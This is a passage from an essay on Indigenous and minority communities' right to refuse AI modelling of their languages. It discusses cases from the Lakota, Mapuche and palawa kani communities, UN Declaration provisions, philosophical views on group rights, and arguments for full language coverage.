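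Other Keiwa-speaking communities have made different choices. At "San Pedro", near El Paso, Texas, the person members regard as the last fluent speaker living there died in 2011. The tribe has since built a word database, and during the Covid pandemic it exchanged digital files of Keiwa words with outside graphic designers to make a children's book. Debenport had not expected a Pueblo community to do that. She links San Pedro's approach to its location on the Mexican border and its favourable view of multilingualism. The loss of fluent speakers may also have influenced it, because a community without them can hardly teach the language through conversation alone.

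Other Indigenous communities have made similar requests. Smart and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kotut and McCrickard on communities that asked researchers, for cultural reasons, not to digitise their language and culture. They conclude that respecting such a wish builds trust between the community and the researchers. Debenport's experience fits this conclusion, since Pueblo communities have worked with her for two decades while she has kept their language out of her publications.

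### palawa kani and Wikipedia

Tasmania had between six and twelve Aboriginal languages before British colonisation, and all of them were lost. The only sound recording of them dates from 1899, when Fanny Cochrane Smith sang into a phonograph. The island's Aboriginal people later combined surviving elements of these languages into a new one, palawa kani, which they write without capital letters. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre has led its teaching since the early 1990s, according to Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language*.

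Annie Reynolds, who coordinates the Centre's language programme, told Global Voices that the public should not have information about the language "until Aborigines themselves are familiar and competent with it". The public cannot borrow or buy the dictionary, though guides on the wukalina Walk, a guided walk in Tasmania, often carry a copy. The walk's page *our language* explains that the restriction gives the community time to become proficient and to pass the language on respectfully.

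The Centre does not keep palawa kani secret, but it wants to choose what outsiders receive and when. A speaker used the language in a eulogy at the state premier's funeral in 2004, a cartoon series on national television has an episode in palawa kani, and anyone can hear a selection of words online.

Wikipedia's article on palawa kani took that choice away. The Centre asked for the article to be removed in 2012 (the date given in Robertson's *Can you own a language?*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, refused. Language Magazine's *Wikipedia Rejects Copyright Claims to palawa kani* quotes its reason: copyright law "simply cannot be used to stop people from using an entire language". The Foundation added that such a broad claim would have chilled free speech and hurt research and education.

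Reynolds's account of the complaint is narrower. She called the page "completely unauthorised" and said that most of its information was wrong, that some of it came from materials the programme had distributed within the Aboriginal community, and that nobody had asked permission to reproduce them. The Foundation was surely right that nobody can hold copyright in a language, but the Centre could hold copyright in its own teaching materials. Copyright does not require an encyclopedia to be accurate, and the Centre's policy may have contributed to the errors, since Wikipedia's volunteers could not check the article against a dictionary they were not allowed to buy.

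The request failed, but Wikimedia's Australian organisation has since moved closer to the Centre's view. It commissioned a white paper from an Indigenous-owned law firm. *CultureStrong Platforms* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026) argues that Indigenous knowledge is not appropriate to reproduce just because it is publicly available, and recommends that Indigenous people lead the writing of a protocol for such content. This proposal is for consultation and does not change Wikipedia's rules. The lawyers also expect Australia to pass a separate law on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property within a few years. Such a law might give communities a claim that copyright does not, though it may be hard to enforce against a foundation based in the United States.

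### The Mapuche letter to Microsoft

In August 2005 a group of Mapuche leaders in Chile, most of them community chiefs, wrote to Bill Gates. Microsoft had agreed with the Chilean government to produce a version of Windows in Mapudungun, the Mapuche language. The full text of the letter appears in Centro de Documentación Mapuche's *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)* (2005).

The leaders argued mainly that only the Mapuche people may manage and develop their language, and that the education ministry, the state's Indigenous development agency and a university had granted themselves that right. They wrote that others had already taken Mapuche land, forests and rivers, and that language and beliefs were "the last resources that we possess".

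The leaders also objected that the project used Azümchefe, a spelling system that specialists had devised with the state's support, while Chilean schools still did not give Mapuche children a proper education in their own language. They expected the software to benefit mainly people who could already afford to use computers. Still, they credited Microsoft with good intentions, asked it to revise the agreement and offered to talk.

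Microsoft launched the software in October 2006. The company said it wanted to help Mapuche people embrace the digital age and to "open a window" so that the rest of the world could reach their cultural riches, according to Neowin's *Chilean tribe take on Microsoft over translation*. Mapuche people who regarded the language as one of the last things they still controlled might not see that as a benefit. By late November Mapuche leaders were trying to take Microsoft to court, according to Long's (2006) Reuters report, *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft*.

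José Calfuqueo, an official at the Indigenous development agency, told Zapata in *El romance entre tecnología y lenguas originarias* (2006) that the project would help revitalise the language and bring it into global digital culture. But the agency was one of the bodies whose authority the chiefs had disputed, so his support was unlikely to satisfy them.

The complaint about spelling is more serious than it may seem. Even the language's name has several spellings. The chiefs wrote "Mapudungun" and Reuters wrote "Mapuzugun". An operating system normally needs one spelling throughout, so Microsoft had to take a side in the spelling dispute to release its product, and a large company's choice may have more influence than a local school's.

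Janke and colleagues report that some Mapuche communities now work with Wikimedia Chile to increase the presence of Mapudungun on Wikimedia's sites. These may not be the communities that wrote to Gates, but their involvement and the chiefs' offer of dialogue suggest that the dispute was mainly about who was in charge, not about computers.

### The Lakota recordings

The Lakota Language Consortium is a non-profit that publishes dictionaries, textbooks and apps. Its founders, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, are not Native American, though most of the consortium's board is. In 2005 Ullrich began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent elder on the Standing Rock Reservation, which straddles North and South Dakota. The tribe at first saw the consortium's work as a way to revive Lakota, according to *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024).

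After Delores Taken Alive died, her grandson Ray, a Lakota teacher, asked the consortium for recordings of her. Ray says Ullrich replied that he could not share them without a grant. Ray then made an online lesson from the consortium's grammar book, for which his grandmother had been a primary source. In January 2021 the learning site Memrise deleted the lesson because the consortium had sent it a copyright notice.

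Ray Taken Alive sets out his objections in the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*. Elders might receive $25 to $50 an hour for recording, while the consortium took in about $1.35 million from sales, classes and services between 2014 and 2018, before costs such as producing books. He also objects to needing an outside body's permission to use his grandmother's words, and paying elders more would not remove that need.

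He does not want to keep Lakota off computers. He asks for the return of all the data, for royalties when others profit from it, and for Lakota and Dakota people to have first claim on any resulting jobs and business. His model is the guardianship licence that Te Hiku uses for its Māori recordings.

The tribe banned the consortium and its founders from its lands in May 2022, and in October 2024 its council voted to sue for the recordings. Other tribes took different positions. In 2023 the consortium tried to have Ray Taken Alive and his wife stripped of their teaching licences. Nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, who kept their licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe, which had previously supported the consortium, sent no letter. The consortium works with three schools on the Oglala Sioux reservation.

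The suit accuses the consortium of breaking contracts and violating a 2015 tribal code that prohibits the sale of cultural resources on the reservation. Under the code, these resources "may include" intangible ones that represent the language. The Lakota Language Consortium's lawyers reply in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the contract claims are too old and that the code does not apply to events before 2015. They also argue that the elders licensed their own work knowingly and for payment. If the code covered these recordings, they say, no member could sell a written story or a film dubbed into Lakota without the council's permission. mctlaw, one of the consortium's law firms, presents this in its summary, *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, as a defence of individual members' right to decide how others use their work.

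All ten releases in the case give the consortium "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use or publish the recordings in current and future formats. That wording would probably cover training a language model, which someone signing in 2007 could hardly have had in mind. The consortium's lawyers also say it sent the tribe twelve recordings in October 2022, with a permanent free licence. That was five months after the ban, and the licence lets the tribe use the recordings but doesn't give it ownership of them.

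*Speaking Authorship*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that the copyright system does not support Indigenous control of languages. Nobody can own a language, so the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre could not use copyright to remove an article about one. The consortium, however, could use copyright to remove a Lakota teacher's lesson, because a publisher can own a textbook.

### Which objections a better model would answer

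The communities' reasons overlap, but they call for different remedies. The table gives the clearest case for each reason and shows whether each of two possible remedies would help: a more accurate model from an outside company, and a model that the community owns.

| Reason for refusing | Clearest case | More accurate outside model | Community-owned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Sinti | Makes it worse | Helps only if outsiders cannot use it |
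| Sacredness | San Ramón | May make it worse | Doubtful |
| Control of quality | palawa kani | Helps in part | Helps |
| Return of value | Lakota | No help without payment or returned data | Helps |
| Authority | Mapuche | No help | Helps if the community agrees on who decides |

The Nazi researchers had to learn Romani before they could use it to spy. With good speech recognition and translation, the police or anyone else could follow a conversation without learning the language. A model under Sinti control would carry the same risk if somebody leaked it or a government demanded access. Refusal also deprives Romani speakers of relatively little, because they all speak the language of the country they live in too.

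San Ramón is the best evidence that ownership may not be enough. The tribe owned its dictionary and restricted who could see it, and still decided to stop writing its language. A language model would be harder to control than a dictionary, because nobody can simply delete a sentence from it. If San Pedro shared its Keiwa materials with a developer, as it is presumably entitled to do, the resulting model would also handle a language that San Ramón keeps unwritten.

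Better accuracy would resolve Reynolds's complaint about errors in palawa kani, but not her objection that Aboriginal people should become competent in it first. That objection might no longer apply once enough of them speak it well. An outside developer would also struggle to reach the necessary accuracy alone. Nobody alive grew up with the original languages, so in practice the Centre's programme decides what counts as correct.

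Return of value is probably the easiest demand for a company to meet, since it can pay royalties and return recordings without changing the model. Whisper and similar systems may already cover some of these languages, but a company could still pay.

It is harder to settle who has authority, even for a model that stays in the community, because somebody has to decide on the community's behalf. A developer looking for permission can often find somebody willing to give it. Microsoft got permission for Windows from the Chilean government, but Mapuche chiefs and the state's Indigenous agency disagreed over it. The consortium got individual Lakota elders to sign releases that a tribal council later challenged.

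## The case for a community's right to refuse

Te Hiku, the Mapuche chiefs and the Standing Rock council have different complaints, but they all hold that outsiders need permission from the people whose language it is. People who defend this view usually argue roughly as follows:

1. A language is an inheritance that a people holds collectively.
2. A people has the right to govern what it holds in this way.
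3. Building a model of a language is a use of that inheritance, so the developer needs the people's consent.
4. If the people cannot withhold consent, whatever they give is not consent.
5. So a people may refuse to let anyone model its language, and developers should respect the refusal.

This argument does not depend on how good the model is. A developer who builds an excellent model without the community's consent wrongs its speakers even if most of them like the result, much as a surgeon who operates successfully without consent wrongs the patient. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the argument's steps, and the most doubtful are probably the claim that a people can govern a language at all and the assumption that a people can speak with one voice.

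### What the UN Declaration supports

Defenders of a community's right to govern its data usually cite the United Nations (2007) Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, including oral traditions, literatures, designs, seeds and medicines.

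The examples in Article 31 do not include languages. Article 13 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "revitalize, use, develop and transmit" their languages to future generations, but it doesn't mention control. The Declaration therefore supports a community that withholds its elders' stories more clearly than one that objects to a model of its everyday vocabulary. A defender of the right to refuse can reply that a language is obviously part of a people's cultural heritage and that Article 31 only gives examples. That seems a reasonable reading, but a government that disagreed would have some basis in the text.

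The articles on consent in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples have a similar gap, because they place duties on states and not on companies such as OpenAI. States must seek free, prior and informed consent before they adopt laws or administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples (Article 19). They must also provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without that consent (Article 11).

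The UN's working group on business and human rights has published guidance on what consent requires of companies, as Levi (2026) reports in *ONU publica diretrizes sobre consentimento livre, prévio e informado de povos indígenas*. The group bases consent on self-determination and distinguishes it from consultation. A company that needs people's consent has to accept a refusal, which consultation alone does not require. Global Issues' *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) likewise describes consent as a right to approve or reject activities that affect a people's land, resources or cultural heritage.

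A study by the United Nations expert body on Indigenous rights makes a claim about languages in particular, that Indigenous peoples have the right to participate in decisions affecting them. This is a weaker claim because a right to participate in a decision is less than a right to block it.

The Declaration also covers only Indigenous peoples, so it does not help the Sinti or most users of New Zealand Sign Language. Some defenders want a broader right. The Endangered Languages Project's *ELP Statement on Our Use of AI Tools* commits the organisation to the rights of "Indigenous and minoritized communities" to make such decisions. For non-Indigenous communities, the case has to rest on something else, such as the danger a model would pose to them.

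### Why history matters to the argument

As it stands, the argument would apply equally to French or Japanese, and developers did not ask their speakers for permission either. Its defenders therefore add that states punished people for speaking Indigenous languages, and that companies now sell products in those languages, sometimes to the descendants of the people punished.

New Zealand's English-only schools and Canada's residential schools are both examples of colonial policy. CLEBC's *First Languages Revitalization with AI* lists the residential schools among the colonial policies that still threaten the survival of many languages in Canada. Hill reports that in November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig predicted that companies would take Māori data, make money from it and "sell it back to our own people". Craig compares this with the way colonists surveyed and mapped Māori land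 before taking it. Other Māori experts had warned in June that year of a new digital colonisation unless New Zealand adopted stronger protections, according to Husband's *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (2026).

AI companies did not run the schools that suppressed these languages, so this history is better used to show who profits from the shortage of speakers than to accuse the companies. Suppression is a large part of why so few people speak these languages fluently, and that scarcity makes a well-transcribed recording of an elder valuable. A company that acquires the recording cheaply benefits from the community's loss. This gives the community a strong claim to be asked and paid. It is less clear that the history justifies a complete refusal, and people who want AI to cover every language can cite it too, since schools and courts also excluded these languages.

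A people whose language the state tried to eliminate also has good reason to doubt an outsider's promise to look after that language, even if the outsider is sincere.

### Refusal as more than saying no

Much of the theory of refusal comes from anthropology. The Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson studied disputes over who counts as a member of Kahnawake, the reserve in Quebec she comes from. In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Simpson (2007) describes interviewing a man who had always lived there but was not on the membership list. When she asked about the law behind his situation, he kept replying that nobody seemed to know. Simpson knew that everybody did, but she understood that he wanted to leave the matter there, and she left the details out of her article. She writes that she reached her own limit when more data would neither contribute to Mohawk sovereignty nor complicate outsiders' simplified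 picture of her people.

In a later essay, *Consent's Revenge*, Simpson connects such moments to a wider political stance. People at Kahnawake take every opportunity to remind outsiders whose land they are on, even when it means a longer wait at the border. She also doubts that an agreement between very unequal parties shows much. Indigenous nations signed many North American treaties under duress, in conditions that equal parties would probably never have accepted. Simpson goes further in *The ruse of consent and the anatomy of 'refusal'*, arguing that consent has served to recognise Indigenous people and dispossess them at the same time.

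Suppose a company offers to license a community's recordings but intends to scrape whatever it can find if the community withholds consent. The community can then influence the licence price and perhaps the model's quality, but not whether the model exists. By Simpson's reasoning, a signed licence would be poor evidence that the community agreed to be modelled.

In *R-Words* (2014), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang apply Simpson's ideas to research in general. They argue that refusal is "not just a 'no'", because it also turns attention to the people asking and to what they want the knowledge for. One of their examples is the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon who gave an Arizona State University researcher permission to collect blood samples for a study of diabetes. She and her students also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins. The samples led to more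 than two dozen publications, and some of the results contradicted the tribe's own knowledge, which supported its land claims. The tribe eventually won a settlement from the university.

The case resembles the reuse of old language recordings, since an elder who recorded stories for a dictionary did not agree to their use in training a chatbot. Tuck and Yang also use it to criticise the individual consent form, which treats something shared as one person's property to sign away. People share DNA with their relatives and a language with many more people, so anyone who teaches a model their own Māori also teaches it much of everyone else's.

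The comparison with blood samples fits an archive of family interviews much better than a set of prompted sentences. A blood sample can reveal something about a person's relatives that they would rather not know or publish, but a recording of someone reading place names probably can't.

Tuck and Yang write about social science and offer no general test of which refusals should bind others. They insist that "all refusal is particular" and warn against borrowing Indigenous ideas of sovereignty for other settings. They also suggest that the most effective refusal may be the researcher's own. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer deciding not to train on recordings it already has.

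### What the June 2026 statement demands

The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, has turned the general argument into specific demands in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*. It wrote the statement with the Endangered Languages Project, a US non-profit, and Aidan Pine of Canada's National Research Council. Mahelona of Te Hiku also contributed. The statement was last revised in June 2026.

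They want the community collaborators on a project to own all of its data and models, and to decide how anyone uses synthetic speech in their language. Companies should not release models or data as open source without clear consent from "a community language authority". Consent should continue throughout a project, so a community that agreed to training could still object before the company distributed the model. They also ask companies to support better tools against scraping.

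In *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, Pine and the council mostly advise communities to slow down. They suggest that a community decide what it wants the technology for, vet requests for data, and consider restricting public access to some or all of its material. They present this as information to help communities decide, and do not tell communities to reject AI.

Some of the statement's objections would apply even if a company had everyone's permission. One is a worry that AI projects divert money from the community-led work that keeps a language in use. Another is that demand for electricity can lead to hydroelectric dams on Indigenous land, as in Quebec, where much of Canada's AI computing takes place. The statement also reports communities' fears that someone will imitate the voices of members who have died. It accuses Meta of using scraped recordings and gives examples of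 bad AI output, but these points bear more on whether refusal works and whether models do harm than on who has authority.

The demand for ownership is hard to apply to general chatbots. A community can own a small speech recogniser for its language, but if a chatbot handles a hundred languages, a hundred communities cannot each own all of it. Taken literally, the demand would keep Indigenous languages out of such systems. The authors address the demand to companies that want to support language revitalisation, and may have had dedicated tools in mind. In a separate list of ten questions, they ask companies how they secure consent before creating large language models. A developer could reasonably conclude that a general chatbot needs the community's consent, and that a dedicated tool should also belong to the community.

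### Other statements from late 2026

Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of United Nations University made a similar case in a September 2026 opinion piece for the magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026). They want institutions to ask who has "the power to say no", and they think AI policy should accept that some knowledge should not be digital at all. The piece gives their own views, not UN policy.

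Later that month UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, held a meeting in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the published conclusions call for Indigenous peoples to move from inclusion to real decision-making power, starting with the earliest stages of design. The Mapuche chiefs had raised much the same issue with Microsoft 21 years earlier.

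*A language is not an event* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) argues that deciding whether a language should enter an AI model, and on what terms, is part of that language's future. It draws on the work of the Mexican linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil.

*Who Owns the Future?* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Dan Te Whenua Walker, a technology leader in New Zealand, wants Māori to help shape AI and not merely consume it. Craig's community at Papawai Marae is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host it at the marae. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the New Zealand Sign Language Board, told Dalton-Reedy that people who learn signs from AI should know whether Deaf people helped to make it.

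Few of these people say they would use a right of refusal to keep a language out of AI altogether. Most seem to want the right so they can influence how others build models. It would still matter a good deal, because a company has little reason to negotiate with people who can't refuse.

### Does anyone own a language?

An obvious objection is that nobody owns a language, and facts about its grammar are free to all. Anyone may notice that Māori sentences usually begin with the verb, and publish that fact or use it in a computer program. Simpson anticipates something like this objection when she acknowledges that others can see people's control over access to the knowledge they generate as violating shared standards of justice and truth.

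Some Māori make the objection themselves. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru writes that the language does not belong to one person, to one iwi or even to Māori. Campaigners who wanted everyone to use the language everywhere fought to make it official and get it into schools, and the government's 2018 budget set aside almost $99 million to promote Māori language and culture. Wanting everyone to use the language is at least awkward to combine with demanding that outsiders not model it.

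Defenders can reply that communities claim authority over recordings and their use, and over how others represent the community, none of which requires owning the language. Nobody owns the facts of human anatomy, but a hospital still needs a patient's permission to publish an identifiable scan. Guardianship, the Māori idea behind Te Hiku's licence, is a claim of this kind.

Taiuru's own post supports the reply. In it, Taiuru retells a story in which Māui, a hero of Māori tradition, asks his aunt Hine-Roriki to call her wind so that he can win a race. She refuses, so he traps her voice in a calabash, uses it to call the wind, and won't give it back. Taiuru holds that a voice has a life force and a spirit, and that a speaker can never get a recording back once someone has made it. So someone can deny that anyone owns the Māori language and still think that taking a voice wrongs the speaker.

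Trosterud and two colleagues argue in *Indigenous rights in, over or to research?* that nobody outside a research project should dictate its results, but that researchers have no special right to choose what society studies. Applied to linguistics, this distinction would mean that a community could not declare a fact about its grammar off limits once somebody knew it, but could have a say in whether outsiders come to collect recordings.

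The reply works less well as the data becomes more public. A community has a strong claim to authority over recordings of people who spoke to a station they trusted. Its claim is weaker for a news article published for anyone to read, although publishing for readers isn't the same as agreeing to have the article used to train a model. If a developer used only grammar books, licensed novels and paid volunteers, only the claim about representation would remain, and it would seem to apply equally to a foreigner who learned the language well and wrote novels in it.

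A chatbot differs from a foreign novelist in that it can produce more text in a week than a small community writes in years, and learners may treat its output as correct. But these differences are a stronger argument for a right to correct the model, or to make the company label its output, than for a right to forbid the model. People who regard the language itself as sacred will disagree, and arguments about accuracy or scale are unlikely to change their minds.

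### How far the law goes

Existing law only partly supports a community's right to refuse. New Zealand probably goes further than most countries, since it legally recognises the Māori language as a treasure of the Māori people, and its founding treaty upholds Māori authority over their treasures. But Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse.

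A community's most effective legal tool is probably a contract. Users of Te Hiku's online speech service must sign a binding agreement that prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and using the service to build collections of Māori text or speech. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't bind a company that collects data by scraping the web.

Communities can also attach digital labels to material in public collections, explaining how they want it treated. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in north-eastern North America, have done this with wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force. They help institutions that already want to respect a community's wishes, so they are more useful with a national library than with an anonymous scraper.

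### Who may refuse for everyone?

Even if a people has the right to refuse, somebody has to exercise it. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which limit what outsiders can do to a group, from internal restrictions, which the group imposes on its own members in the name of tradition or solidarity. He accepts many external protections because they can put a minority on fairer terms with the majority, but rejects internal restrictions that take away members' basic liberties.

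Te Hiku's refusal to sell its archive is an external protection, whereas a rule against Māori speakers selling recordings of their own voices would be an internal restriction. Many real demands are both. Removing Māori from OpenAI's chatbot at a tribe's request would protect the tribe from OpenAI but also take a tool away from every Māori person who used it. Kymlicka's test might permit the removal, because losing a chatbot is not usually the loss of a basic liberty, but the people who would lose it should count in the decision.

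Learners who live far from home have a particular claim under Article 14 of the UN Declaration, under which states should help Indigenous children, including those outside their communities, to get an education in their own language where possible. But Article 35 lets Indigenous peoples determine what responsibilities individuals have to their communities. The Declaration therefore supports both a learner in the city and an elder who tells her to wait, and it doesn't rank their claims.

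Other philosophers are more suspicious of group rights. Chandran Kukathas, in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), argues that cultural groups have shifting boundaries and contain elites whose interests differ from those of ordinary members. He would keep rights with individuals and protect members mainly through their freedom to leave the group. Susan Moller Okin warned in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that the people who speak for a group are often its older men, and she wanted younger women in particular to have a say.

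Simpson describes a case that fits Okin's warning. Canada's Indian Act took legal Indian status away from women who married men without it, but gave that status to white women who married Indian men. Councils on the reserves upheld the rule when the women asked to come home. The women sued the Canadian government and lost, and Canada changed the law in the mid-1980s only after they had gone to the United Nations. But the group's restriction of its own women was partly imposed from outside, because the rule came from the Canadian state and, at Kahnawake, had displaced an older system that traced descent through the mother's clan.

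Kukathas's remedy, the freedom to leave, does not work well for languages. Leaving a religious community doesn't take the religion away from those who stay, but someone who leaves a language community and sells a company hundreds of hours of speech helps that company model the language of everyone who speaks it. A community therefore can't fully control whether a model exists if its members are completely free.

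Rival bodies make a community's right to refuse harder to apply. Trosterud and colleagues, who work on language technology for the Sámi of northern Europe, find disagreement both within and between Indigenous communities. Some oppose any research by outsiders on their language, some welcome research but keep the data, and others would publish every text for anyone to build models on. One of the labels Kukutai describes marks research data in which several communities have rights. A researcher can learn from it that there is more than one party to ask, but not what to do when they disagree.

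Te Hiku had a conflict of interest when it criticised the US company Lionbridge for collecting Māori voices, because it was building Māori speech technology itself. Taiuru describes the two as competing "for the right to digitise te reo Māori", and complains that Māori have long charged for dictionaries while "no one speaks out until it threatens a Māori owned business directly".

Te Hiku is a non-profit that belongs to five iwi, so nobody there would get rich, but it would still gain if Māori speakers gave their recordings to it rather than to Lionbridge. This weakens its standing to tell other Māori what to do with their voices, though it doesn't undermine its refusal to sell its own archive, since anyone may decline to supply a competitor. A body that benefits from a refusal should ideally have someone independent confirm the refusal.

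### A community split three ways

An invented example shows how much a community's decision can depend on the rule used to make it. Suppose a language community has 1,000 adults. Four hundred, mostly elders and their families, want no model of the language. Another 250 want a community-run model. The remaining 350, mostly in distant cities, want the language in ordinary chatbots. The first and third groups would both accept a community-run model as their second choice.

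No option has a majority. If everyone votes for one of the three, "no model" wins with 400 votes. But if the community votes on the options in pairs, the community-run model beats no model by 600 to 400 and outside chatbots by 650 to 350, even though it is the first choice of the smallest group. Majority rule can therefore produce either a refusal or a model, depending on the voting method.

Now suppose each of the three groups has a veto over building anything. The elders' group can block both kinds of model, even if it has 40 members instead of 400. But a veto protects whatever situation already exists. If a company has already scraped the language and released a model, and the community needs all three groups' agreement to request its removal, the city group can block the request. This is a good reason to insist on the word "prior" in free, prior and informed consent, because a company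 that acts first determines which situation the veto protects.

Under individual opt-in, each person decides only about their own voice. If everyone in the city group records one hour for a company, it gets 350 hours, more than the 310 that Te Hiku collected in its competition. That might well be enough for a first speech recogniser. It would handle the language of all 1,000 people, including the elders who kept their recordings out of it, though probably with a bias towards the way people speak in the cities.

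None of these rules is neutral, and no single one seems right for every refusal. A veto makes sense for a family whose grandmother was recorded. A shared archive needs some kind of collective decision, and individual choice suits new recordings of everyday speech.

### What would make a refusal legitimate

A refusal first needs a mandate. Under Article 18 of the Declaration, Indigenous peoples choose their representatives by their own procedures, so a developer cannot insist on a referendum, but it can ask who made the decision, whom they consulted, and whether they stand to gain. In one of their ten questions, Pine and the two organisations ask how companies check that the speakers they work with have the "mandate and authority" to share what belongs to their community. It is fair to ask something similar of people who refuse. The authors would have to answer it too, since they write as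 practitioners, engineers and researchers, and they leave "community language authority" undefined.

A community's refusal need not meet the same standard of proof as its consent. Companies that scraped the web did not seek a mandate from anyone, so it would be self-serving for them to demand one only from people who object. A mistaken pause is also easier to reverse than a mistaken release, because a developer can train a model later but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A credible objection from a recognised body therefore seems enough to justify a pause, but permanently excluding a whole language should require much broader support.

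The people refusing should also say exactly what they refuse. A refusal might cover a particular archive, a dialect, ceremonial speech, commercial use or any model at all. A wider refusal affects more people, so it needs a stronger mandate. Te Hiku can clearly refuse use of its own archive, but it would need support from many other iwi to refuse on behalf of Māori as a whole.

Refusals also need review. If consent must continue throughout a project, an old refusal should not bind people forever either, especially those who were children when others made it. San Ramón reversed its decision to write its language down, and the palawa kani programme restricts outsiders only until Aboriginal people are competent in the language. Where the last fluent speakers are old, waiting can cause permanent losses. A community can reduce these losses by continuing to record its elders while refusing to let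 anyone train models on the recordings.

Finally, individual members need some room to disagree. A speaker should be free to record her own everyday speech for anyone she likes, and to use any tools that exist, without losing her place in the community. That freedom wouldn't extend to ceremonies or the shared archive, so the community could still withhold the recordings that would make an outside model good.

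## The case for covering every language

Geneva Hakaraia-Tino, a Māori disability advocate in Auckland, has cerebral palsy and talks through a speech-generating device. Unlike most Māori speakers, she needs software that speaks Māori to hold a conversation in te reo Māori, and in 2023 no such device had a Māori voice. She had spent several years leading a project to create a Māori voice. In July that year Te Puni Kōkiri (2023), New Zealand's Ministry of Māori Development, announced that it was funding a feasibility study, with Te Hiku Media as a partner.

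People who think AI should cover every language point out that it is becoming an ordinary way to get health information, schooling, work and public services. People whose language it doesn't handle get worse answers, pay more, or switch to a language it does handle. They did not choose their first language, and the poorest of them are usually the least able to get around the problem. Supporters of full coverage conclude that the companies that build these systems, and the states that bring them into public life, owe speakers of every language a version that works.

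*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Meta speech recognition project, argues that failing to build such tools for small languages "is itself a decision", one that deepens existing inequality. On this view, leaving a language out needs as much justification as modelling it.

### What a missing language costs

Much of the web is closed to people who read only a small language. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the paper on an earlier Meta translation project, cites an estimate that about 26% of internet users speak English but 64% of websites are in English. A Tigrinya speaker interviewed for the paper said that poor translation further limits what Ethiopians can get from the web once they are online, and that language can keep people out of education and jobs. Another interviewee recalled that during the Covid pandemic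 older people depended on relatives who were good with technology to get translated health advice.

Language technology research has neglected most of Ghana's 73 living Indigenous languages. In *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), who updated their searches in July 2026, found 36 relevant studies, heavily weighted towards Twi, and almost nothing on the other 70 or so languages. The government sponsors only 11 languages for teaching in the first years of school, so a Ghanaian child may speak a language at home that neither the school nor any software uses. According to the review, the shortage of language tools also obstructs healthcare in remote communities.

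Using AI in a poorly covered language can cost more money. AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a fragment of text the model processes as one unit, and models tend to split words in these languages into more tokens. A question that takes twice as many tokens as its English equivalent costs twice as much. Using AI in these languages can also take more time. A Bhojpuri speaker told Costa-jussà and colleagues that correcting a machine translation took longer than translating the sentence by hand.

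Keren and colleagues warn that younger speakers may switch languages, which would harm the language they leave as well. They add that many small languages are mainly oral, so their folktales and political speeches exist as recordings that nobody can search. Speech recognition would help people search these archives, which is much what Te Hiku wanted for its own.

States arguably have a stronger duty than companies because some have already promised to use these languages. The constitutions of Mexico and Bolivia recognise Indigenous languages as national languages. According to *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager et al., 2023), this obliges both states to translate their laws and official documents, which they have not done. Machine translation could help human translators with this large task. Smart and colleagues use the term "linguistic disenfranchisement"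 for denying people education in their own language or excluding local languages from government and the economy.

These arguments don't quite establish a duty to build a model. A clinic that owes its patients an explanation in their own language could hire an interpreter, who would probably do it better than a model. But most clinics have never had interpreters for most languages and are unlikely to get them. That is a good reason to want software, though a community might reasonably prefer that the state spend the money on speakers of its language.

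The argument for coverage is strongest where many people speak no well-covered language, as in parts of Ethiopia and Ghana. The Sinti and nearly all Māori also speak a well-covered language, so a gap in coverage mostly deprives them of a chance to use and pass on their own. The same is true of most of the communities known for refusing. The people who most need coverage are therefore mostly not the people who refuse it, and a developer could do a great deal for the first group without overriding the second.

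### What speakers say when asked

Mager and colleagues asked Indigenous people in the Americas what they thought of machine translation for their languages. Twenty-two language activists, teachers and community leaders filled in a 12-question online questionnaire with room for comments. They came from about a dozen peoples, including the Aymara, Maya, Nahua, Quechua and Zapotec. The researchers also held longer conversations with a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist.

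A strong majority of the 22 respondents thought a translation system would benefit their language. Seventeen said their community placed no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders, and one wrote that "no one has the right to restrict the spread of the language". Asked what the system should translate, 15 chose everyday talk, 14 chose medicine, 14 chose science and education, and 14 chose culture. Respondents hoped to use the system in hospitals and government offices, and some thought it would raise the status of their languages.

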